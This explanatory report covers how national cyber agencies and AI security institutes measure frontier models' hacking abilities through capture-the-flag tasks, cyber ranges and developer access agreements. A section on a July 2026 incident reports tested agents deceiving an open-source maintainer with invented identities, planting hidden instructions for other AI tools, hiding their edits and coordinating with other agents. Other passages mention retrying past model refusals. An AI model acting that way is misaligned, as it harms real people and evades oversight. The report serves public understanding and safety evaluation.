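# How national cyber agencies work together to monitor AI cyber capabilities

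## What cyber agencies do and why AI models concern them

National cyber agencies are government bodies that defend a country's computer networks and advise companies, public services and households on defending their own. In the past few years they have also begun to track how well frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They do part of this work together because only a few companies build the models, and because every country uses the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment, so a flaw that a model finds in one place usually exists everywhere.

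The partnership with the longest public record on this subject is the Five Eyes, through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from these countries signed a joint statement on frontier AI. The copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) names the parent organisations of the first five agencies in the table below, but not the sixth's.

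| Agency | Country | Parent organisation | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Signals intelligence service |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Signals intelligence service |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Signals intelligence service |
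| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | Signals intelligence service |
| Cybersecurity Directorate | United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence service |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | United States | Department of Homeland Security | Civilian department |

Five of the six agencies belong to services that collect foreign communications and electronic data for their governments. The sixth, CISA, works in much the same way as the UK's NCSC but answers to the US Department of Homeland Security, according to ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*.

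Cyber agencies in different countries do much the same everyday work. They take reports of attacks, help victims recover, issue warnings and protect government networks. The UK government created its NCSC in 2016 by combining parts of GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5 into one "National Technical Authority" for cyber security. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security opened in 2018, according to its *About the Cyber Centre*, and leads the federal response to cyber incidents. New Zealand's NCSC was founded in 2011 and in July 2024 absorbed CERT NZ, the national team that received incident reports from the public, according to its *Mō mātou Who we are*. Another of its pages dates the merger to 2023. The United States divides the work between the NSA, which protects national security systems and the companies that supply the military, and CISA, which coordinates the protection of the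 infrastructure that civilians rely on.

Being part of an intelligence service affects both what a cyber agency knows and what it can tell others. ASD's *Strategic objectives* assign the agency foreign signals intelligence, offensive cyber operations in support of the armed forces, and civilian cyber security. NSA's *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019) announced a similar combination, a new directorate that joined the agency's foreign intelligence and cyber defence missions in October 2019. People who defend networks can learn from collected intelligence which attackers are active and what tools they use, but outsiders see only what the service chooses to declassify. Offensive and defensive work are also in constant tension, because an organisation that breaks into foreign systems has a use for the same flaws that its defensive arm wants repaired.

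### AI security institutes and regulators

Most cyber agencies are not the main testers of AI models; in the UK and the United States, that job falls largely to separate government bodies called AI security institutes, or AI safety institutes in some countries. The UK's AI Security Institute, which added "security" to its name in February 2025, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and tests leading models before and after release, according to its *About* page. It studies whether models can help with cyber attacks, along with other subjects such as whether they behave as their developers intend. It was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Its American counterpart, formerly the Center for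 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Now called CAISSI, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Regulators can require companies to do things and penalise those that refuse, powers that cyber agencies mostly lack. The UK's NCSC tells victims of attacks that it is not a regulator and will not pass their information to one without asking first. New Zealand's NCSC, however, counts some regulatory functions among its services.

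Each kind of body therefore sees a different part of the problem. An AI institute can examine a model closely, sometimes before its release, but testing doesn't show who is using the model against whom. A cyber agency learns about attackers through intelligence and from victims who ask for help, but it doesn't automatically see unreleased models, and it misses victims who don't report attacks. Regulators can require reports, but only of events the law specifies. For example, *Incident reporting*, a UK government paper on gaps in British rules, noted that a company had no duty to report an attacker who had entered its network but not yet disrupted anything. When a company did have to report an incident, it had 72 hours to tell its regulator, which then told the NCSC.

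Combining these views is hard, even within one country. The NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator have a memorandum on sharing information. The Record reported that, under this memorandum, the regulator passes on information about incidents in anonymous, aggregated form, and gives specific details only when a case is of national significance. Neither body identifies victims to the other, because both reasonably fear that companies would otherwise stop reporting incidents.

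### One flaw, from discovery to repair

An example makes the basic terms easier to follow. Suppose a company sells a program that lets engineers at water utilities log in from home. When an engineer forgets a password, the program emails a six-digit code and compares it with the code the engineer types in. The programmer who wrote the password-reset page twelve years ago overlooked one case. If a request arrives without a code field, the program skips the comparison and accepts the new password.

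That oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It is also a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because the maker does not know of the flaw or has not yet repaired it. A criminal group then notices the missing check and writes an exploit. This forty-line script sends a reset request without a code to each copy of the program it can reach, sets a new administrator password and logs in.

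One utility spots strange logins and calls its national cyber agency, which alerts the software company. The company adds the missing check and sends its customers an update, called a patch. The flaw then changes from a zero-day to what the glossary of the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* calls a known, or n-day, vulnerability. It remains dangerous because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out an exploit that will succeed against every utility that has not installed the patch.

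A frontier model could take part at almost any point in this story, but seldom by answering a single question. It would normally run inside a harness, the software around a model that plans its tasks, gives it tools and checks its output. The harness might feed the model the program's code one file at a time, start a test copy of the program, send the requests the model proposes and record whether any of them led to a login. That last step separates real flaws from the model's plausible mistakes. The same model can look much stronger or weaker depending on the harness, which complicates any claim about what a model "can do".

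### What a model speeds up

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it have been the difficult steps in an attack. In a note of 9 April, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) explained that serious vulnerabilities used to take rare expertise, deep knowledge of a system and a lot of time to find, so many lay undiscovered for years. Each generation of frontier models has made them easier to find. A model can read all of a program's code, including parts that skilled people have had no reason to read closely, which is how the missing check in the example survived for twelve years. AI also speeds up other steps. By May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study their targets, research vulnerabilities, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. It said that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of disclosure,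 and it expected AI to shorten that time.

Defenders can use the same abilities. The company in the example could have run a model over its own code before selling the program, and the utility could use one to pick out the odd logins sooner. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, covers both hardening systems and detecting threats. Governments have also started using models for defence. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a London conference in June 2026 that models were finding vulnerabilities inside the UK government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that models find vulnerabilities already present in existing software rather than adding new ones,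 so attackers lose the use of any flaw that the software's maker repairs first.

AI models still alarm the agencies, largely because the last step, installing the patch, remains slow. The water utility has to schedule an outage and test that the update does not stop the pumps, and a model does little to shorten either. Defenders also have to patch every machine running the program, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works. Software that its maker no longer supports will probably never get a patch. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that all defenders would have access to AI by 2027, and expected a divide between the systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not.

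### Four ways of keeping watch

Monitoring AI cyber capabilities consists of four activities: testing models, watching attackers, collecting reports of vulnerabilities, and reading what developers disclose.

Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of its abilities, and it can be done before any harm occurs. Its value depends on access to the model and on how closely the test resembles a real network. Watching attackers shows actual use, and agencies have many attacks to study. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. But it is hard to tell whether attackers used AI, because an exploit written by a model may look just like one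 written by a person. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, proposed treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as an indirect sign that attackers were using AI effectively. This evidence is weak because attacks can increase for many other reasons, and it arrives only after the damage.

Vulnerability reports are a third source. If models are finding many flaws, software makers and agencies should receive more reports, although people who report flaws need not say how they found them, and attackers do not report theirs. Finally, agencies read what developers publish about their own models, which is the quickest source but the least independent. For example, the Australian note of 9 April 2026 appeared two days after the blog post that prompted it, by the developer Anthropic, and attributed its account of the model's discoveries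 to the company.

### From the first guidelines to Mythos Preview

The agencies' first large joint publication on AI was about protecting AI systems from attack. In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and CISA led the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, including the Five Eyes, Chile, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* dates the launch to 27 November; CISA (2023), in a notice dated 26 November, counts 23 organisations behind the text. The guidelines apply to all AI systems, not only frontier models. The text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) deals mainly with dangers such as corrupted training data, stolen models and hidden instructions that make a system misbehave, and mentions AI as an attacker's tool only in passing. The agencies asked developers to release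 models only after security testing, but left that testing to the developers.

The NCSC took up the other problem two months later, in a forecast published on 24 January 2024. The forecast drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research, and used set phrases such as "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", each of which stands for a range of probability. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for example by writing phishing emails without the usual mistakes. For malware and exploits, it expected minimal gains for organised criminals and only a realistic possibility of gains for the most capable states, because the work would still rely on human expertise. The NCSC said the forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI over the following two years, and that this assumption needed review.

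The minister Pat McFadden presented the second forecast on 7 May 2025 as a newly declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC now judged that AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which it had treated as secondary sixteen months earlier, was highly likely to be the most significant development. It still thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved, but it also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

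Eleven months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits on its own, and it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* from New Zealand's NCSC. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, a programme with technology companies and cyber agencies to prepare for such models. This does not strictly refute the 2025 forecast, which concerned attacks rather than abilities. But the forecast depended on skilled people remaining necessary, which was now much harder to assume.

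The agencies had some warning. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that its coming models would pose a high cyber security risk, and the Australians called the April developments "not unexpected". Official warnings still followed quickly. After the Australian note of 9 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in an open letter to British business leaders on 15 April that AI was becoming capable of work that had previously needed rare expertise, as Computer Weekly reported. New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April. That month, in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given at the UK NCSC's conference in Glasgow, Jarvis (2026) called on AI companies to work with government. By June, the six Five Eyes agencies were speaking jointly of a timeline of months, and the UK NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had forecast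 in the lecture hosted by RUSI that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in ageing technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

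## How governments measure a model's ability to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model. This meant the British government did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and the NCSC advises it on its harder tests. AISI also discusses the weaknesses of those tests publicly and at some length, so outsiders can judge how much the results prove.

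### Puzzles and their limits

The simplest test is a puzzle called a "capture the flag" challenge. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. A puzzle based on the water utility in the earlier example would contain just the login program with its faulty password-reset page, and a flag that only an administrator could read. Marking takes no judgement, because the tester only has to check whether the model returned the right text.

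AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks, which cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working out how a finished program operates without its source code (reverse engineering), attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest level suits someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest usually requires more than ten years in the field. AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time, and only eight of those are at the highest level.

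Models improved quickly on these puzzles. Their success rate on apprentice tasks, which suit people with one to three years' experience, rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the science department that then ran AISI. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

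Small differences between scores mean little. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news. But Mythos Preview's two published scores, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than that, so the puzzles can't show which model is better.

AISI also uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". This is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*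 (2026), and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

By that point AISI was running out of hard tasks. Both models solved nearly all of the longest ones in the suite, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. If a model passes every task, the test shows only the minimum it can do. AISI said that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon reliably.

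Even a very hard puzzle leaves out most of the steps in an attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute stopped relying on adapted public puzzles because they were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders do. AISI began building its own cyber ranges, with several operating systems and realistic network layouts. In a range, the model has to carry out the later steps of an attack itself. After getting past the water utility's login page, for example, it would still have to find out which machines lie behind it, steal an engineer's password and work towards the computer that controls the pumps.

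Long chains of steps are hard because small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry a failed step would finish a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Real agents can notice that a step has failed and try something else, so a cyber range partly measures how well a model recovers from its mistakes.

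### The Last Ones

The range behind AISI's April results, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which include scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next and reverse-engineering software. AISI ran the models in a fairly standard harness with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testers, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

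Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Some obstacle after the halfway point stopped Mythos Preview in most runs, but it could finish when it got past that obstacle.

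GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. gentic.news reported that it finished two runs in ten, while Help Net Security reported in May that it finished three in ten. In that later round, Mythos Preview finished six runs in ten. It also finished three in ten on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April it had failed every attempt at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

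Ten runs are too few to rank the models. If a model finishes three of ten runs, its true success rate could be between 7% and 65% (a 95% confidence interval). If it finishes six, the range is 26% to 88%. But an attacker may not need a reliable model. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works, provided nobody notices the failures.

AISI left human defenders and defensive software out of its range The Last Ones, and did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. It also planted the vulnerabilities and the route connecting them. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It added that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that it would build harder ones.

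### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, models that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. Testers commonly did both, because a real attacker would have internet access and the filters hide what a model can do.

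On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. When it reviewed the records, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

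A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one long effort. It researched the people who maintained the open-source project, then invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might read and follow them. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

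The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to separate it from AISI's other systems. They were trying to solve the range, and in some runs an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks, because it had not thought this necessary. AISI is still unsure when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

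AISI then changed how it tests. It now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, which models previously had by default in its ranges, and it is building controls over which outside systems a range can reach. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, because the general security monitoring it had relied on sent alerts only afterwards. It is also checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, and searching the records of past tests for similar behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is due to do an outside review.

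The incident also affects how to interpret test scores. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Statistics on repeated runs usually assume that the runs are separate trials of the same model, but these runs no longer were. Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of contact, but it also denies the model tools that a real attacker could download, so a safer test may underestimate the model's abilities.

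### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest cyber range so far on 1 December 2026. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI planted no route through the network, so a model had to find one that the designers did not know about.

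The company manages its accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. AISI divided them into three "forests", self-contained groups of accounts and machines, for the corporate network, its management and the research department. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and endpoint protection software monitors individual computers for malicious activity. Many of these measures are meant to contain an intruder who has already taken over one machine.

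The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no username or password for any of the company's accounts. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research department and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows will often accept this kind of hash in place of the password, so anyone who has the administrator's hash can take control of the department's Windows systems.

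It tested three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
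| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. The most widely quoted figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for each attempt at the much easier Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because AISI thinks that model might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

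To get in, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI was particularly struck by this approach, which it had not seen models use in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second criterion.

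AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did so the first time AISI used it. The range therefore has the same problem as the puzzles. If a better model also succeeds every time, only its speed and cost will show the improvement, as they already do for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. Building the range took five months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so a new range can be out of date by the time AISI finishes it.

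### What made the test easier

AISI had intended the models to compromise the range's outward-facing machines before reaching its internal network. But an error in the router's configuration let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. These services included the domain controllers, the servers that check logins. The models still had no passwords, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got in. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the models move through a hardened network, but not of how well they break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

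No security team watched the network. The endpoint protection worked automatically, but nobody investigated its alerts, disconnected machines or reset passwords during the many hours that a typical run took. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes stored login secrets harder to steal, because it did not work well inside the simulation. This may have affected the results, since the models' goal was a login secret, but AISI published no comparison with the feature on. The machines also lacked any patches issued since September 2026.

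AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. Disabling them makes sense for measuring ability, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cyber requests and checks on customers who want fewer restrictions, according to Thesis9.

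Other conditions made the test harder, since the models had no internet access, no human guidance and only the one harness that AISI gave them. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI also monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test. The simulated company had no cloud services, no real employees and none of the forgotten old systems that most real companies accumulate. These differences could have made the test easier or harder, because a model had fewer machines to search but also nobody to trick and fewer neglected weak points to find.

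### What twelve successes prove

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. Let p be the true probability that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability of twelve successes in a row is p multiplied by itself twelve times, or p¹². For a p of 50%, that would be about 1 in 4,000, so a model that succeeds only half the time would almost never produce this result. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which the result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

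p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The true success rate is therefore above about 78% with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, with eleven successes, the lower limit is about 76%. Similarly, a model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 22%.

AISI ran all twelve attacks on one company's network, using the same model against the same machines, with the same missing patches and faulty router. The results therefore show how much the outcome varies when the attack is repeated on that network, but not how much it would vary between companies. If the attacks depended on the router error, correcting it might turn all twelve successes into failures.

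Success on one range is weak evidence that a model could break into other networks. Applied to networks instead of runs, the same formula gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/1), or 5%, for one success on one network. Even the claim that the model could break into more than 5% of networks would be justified only if AISI had picked its network at random from real ones, but AISI built the network for the test. To raise the lower limit to 78% for companies in general, a tester would need twelve successes on twelve real networks chosen at random.

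*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, is a useful check because it covers the same model on different targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. On Zero Energy, one of these two models succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. The gap might be much smaller on a network with an alert security team, which would also test evasion.

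### A floor and a warning

AISI and the NCSC emphasized different sides of the result on the same day. AISI called it "a floor, not a ceiling" and said the models' real abilities probably go beyond what it had published, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

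The two statements are compatible. AISI was describing how well the models can perform, and a better harness, a larger budget or expert guidance would probably improve their results. Haigh was describing what would happen on other networks, where defenders may be watching. The router error complicates AISI's claim, though, because it made this attack easier. The result shows that the models can do at least this much from inside a network like this one, but AISI has not yet measured how often they could break in from outside.

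Many real organisations have weaker security than Zero Energy, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh based this judgement on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, which AISI's range could not measure. The post also urged organisations to reassess their defences.

### How long before anyone can use such a model

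An agency that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has some time to prepare, because the developer controls who uses the model and can monitor them, block requests or withdraw it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model permanently gives up that control, since anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. AISI therefore measures how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It matches each new open-weight model to an older closed model of similar ability and compares their release dates.

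GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model that AISI tested, and it trailed closed models by four to seven months. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks and by more than seven on The Last Ones. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI treats results from ranges such as The Last Ones as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer ranges and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

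Safeguards hardly slowed AISI down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with an open model could therefore afford many failed attempts, although more attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

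The gap between open and closed models may change. In AISI's tests, open models had caught up only with closed models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned that this doesn't show whether they will match the jumps that followed. Haigh assumed they will and, citing a lag of four to six months, expected open models comparable to the Astras during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, open models would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

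Attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait the four to seven months it takes open-weight models to catch up. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to DSIT, although the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. For other attackers, the open-weight gap gives agencies most of their warning time. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before its release, so early access added only days.

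## How agencies get access to models and to developers' information

AISI relies on developers' cooperation and cannot require them to provide their models. It was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026 because OpenAI chose to supply it. In September, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Most governments also rely on developers' cooperation, because the companies with the strongest models are American.

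Governments get to know a model in four main ways:

| Route | Who decides | What the government gets | What it can pass to another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | The developer, sometimes under pressure from its own government | The model before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Findings and methods, as far as confidentiality terms allow |
| Restricted programme for defenders | The developer, and for some American models also the US government | A strong model with looser safeguards, for defensive work | Mainly the vulnerabilities it finds |
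| Ordinary purchase | The developer, unless its government restricts exports | The public version with its safeguards on | Its own observations, though allies can usually buy the same model |
| Legal duty to report | The legislature | Accounts of serious incidents after they happen | Whatever the law permits |

### The American arrangement

In the United States, developers share unreleased models mainly under agreements with CAISI, the NIST centre since renamed CAISSI. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often remove or weaken the models' safeguards before testing, as they do for AISI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff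 from other parts of government can take part, so the results can reach national security officials without being published.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the cyber agencies a larger role. It required the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and others. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose the "trusted partners" that will also get the model early. Separately, CISA must help federal agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

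Under the order, US agencies would normally get access to a model before allied agencies do. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, as well as before public sale, so this applies even to a foreign agency that qualifies as a trusted partner. The order also calls for nondisclosure rules to protect what developers hand over, and these could limit what the NSA may tell an ally about a particular model.

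Most details of how the scheme works in practice are secret. The White House finished the detailed framework in early August and went through it with companies, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official acknowledged this in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but said the White House was not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material.

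Some details have come from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials want to test a version that is nearly ready for launch, which makes the test a better guide to the product but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find. During the review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so the government may not see them before attackers do.

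On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public and Congress need to know the standards and procedures, and that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a rival bill, objected to the security agencies' role and wants a civilian body in charge. Allies might find it easier to deal openly with a civilian body, but it would have less of the intelligence needed to judge a threat.

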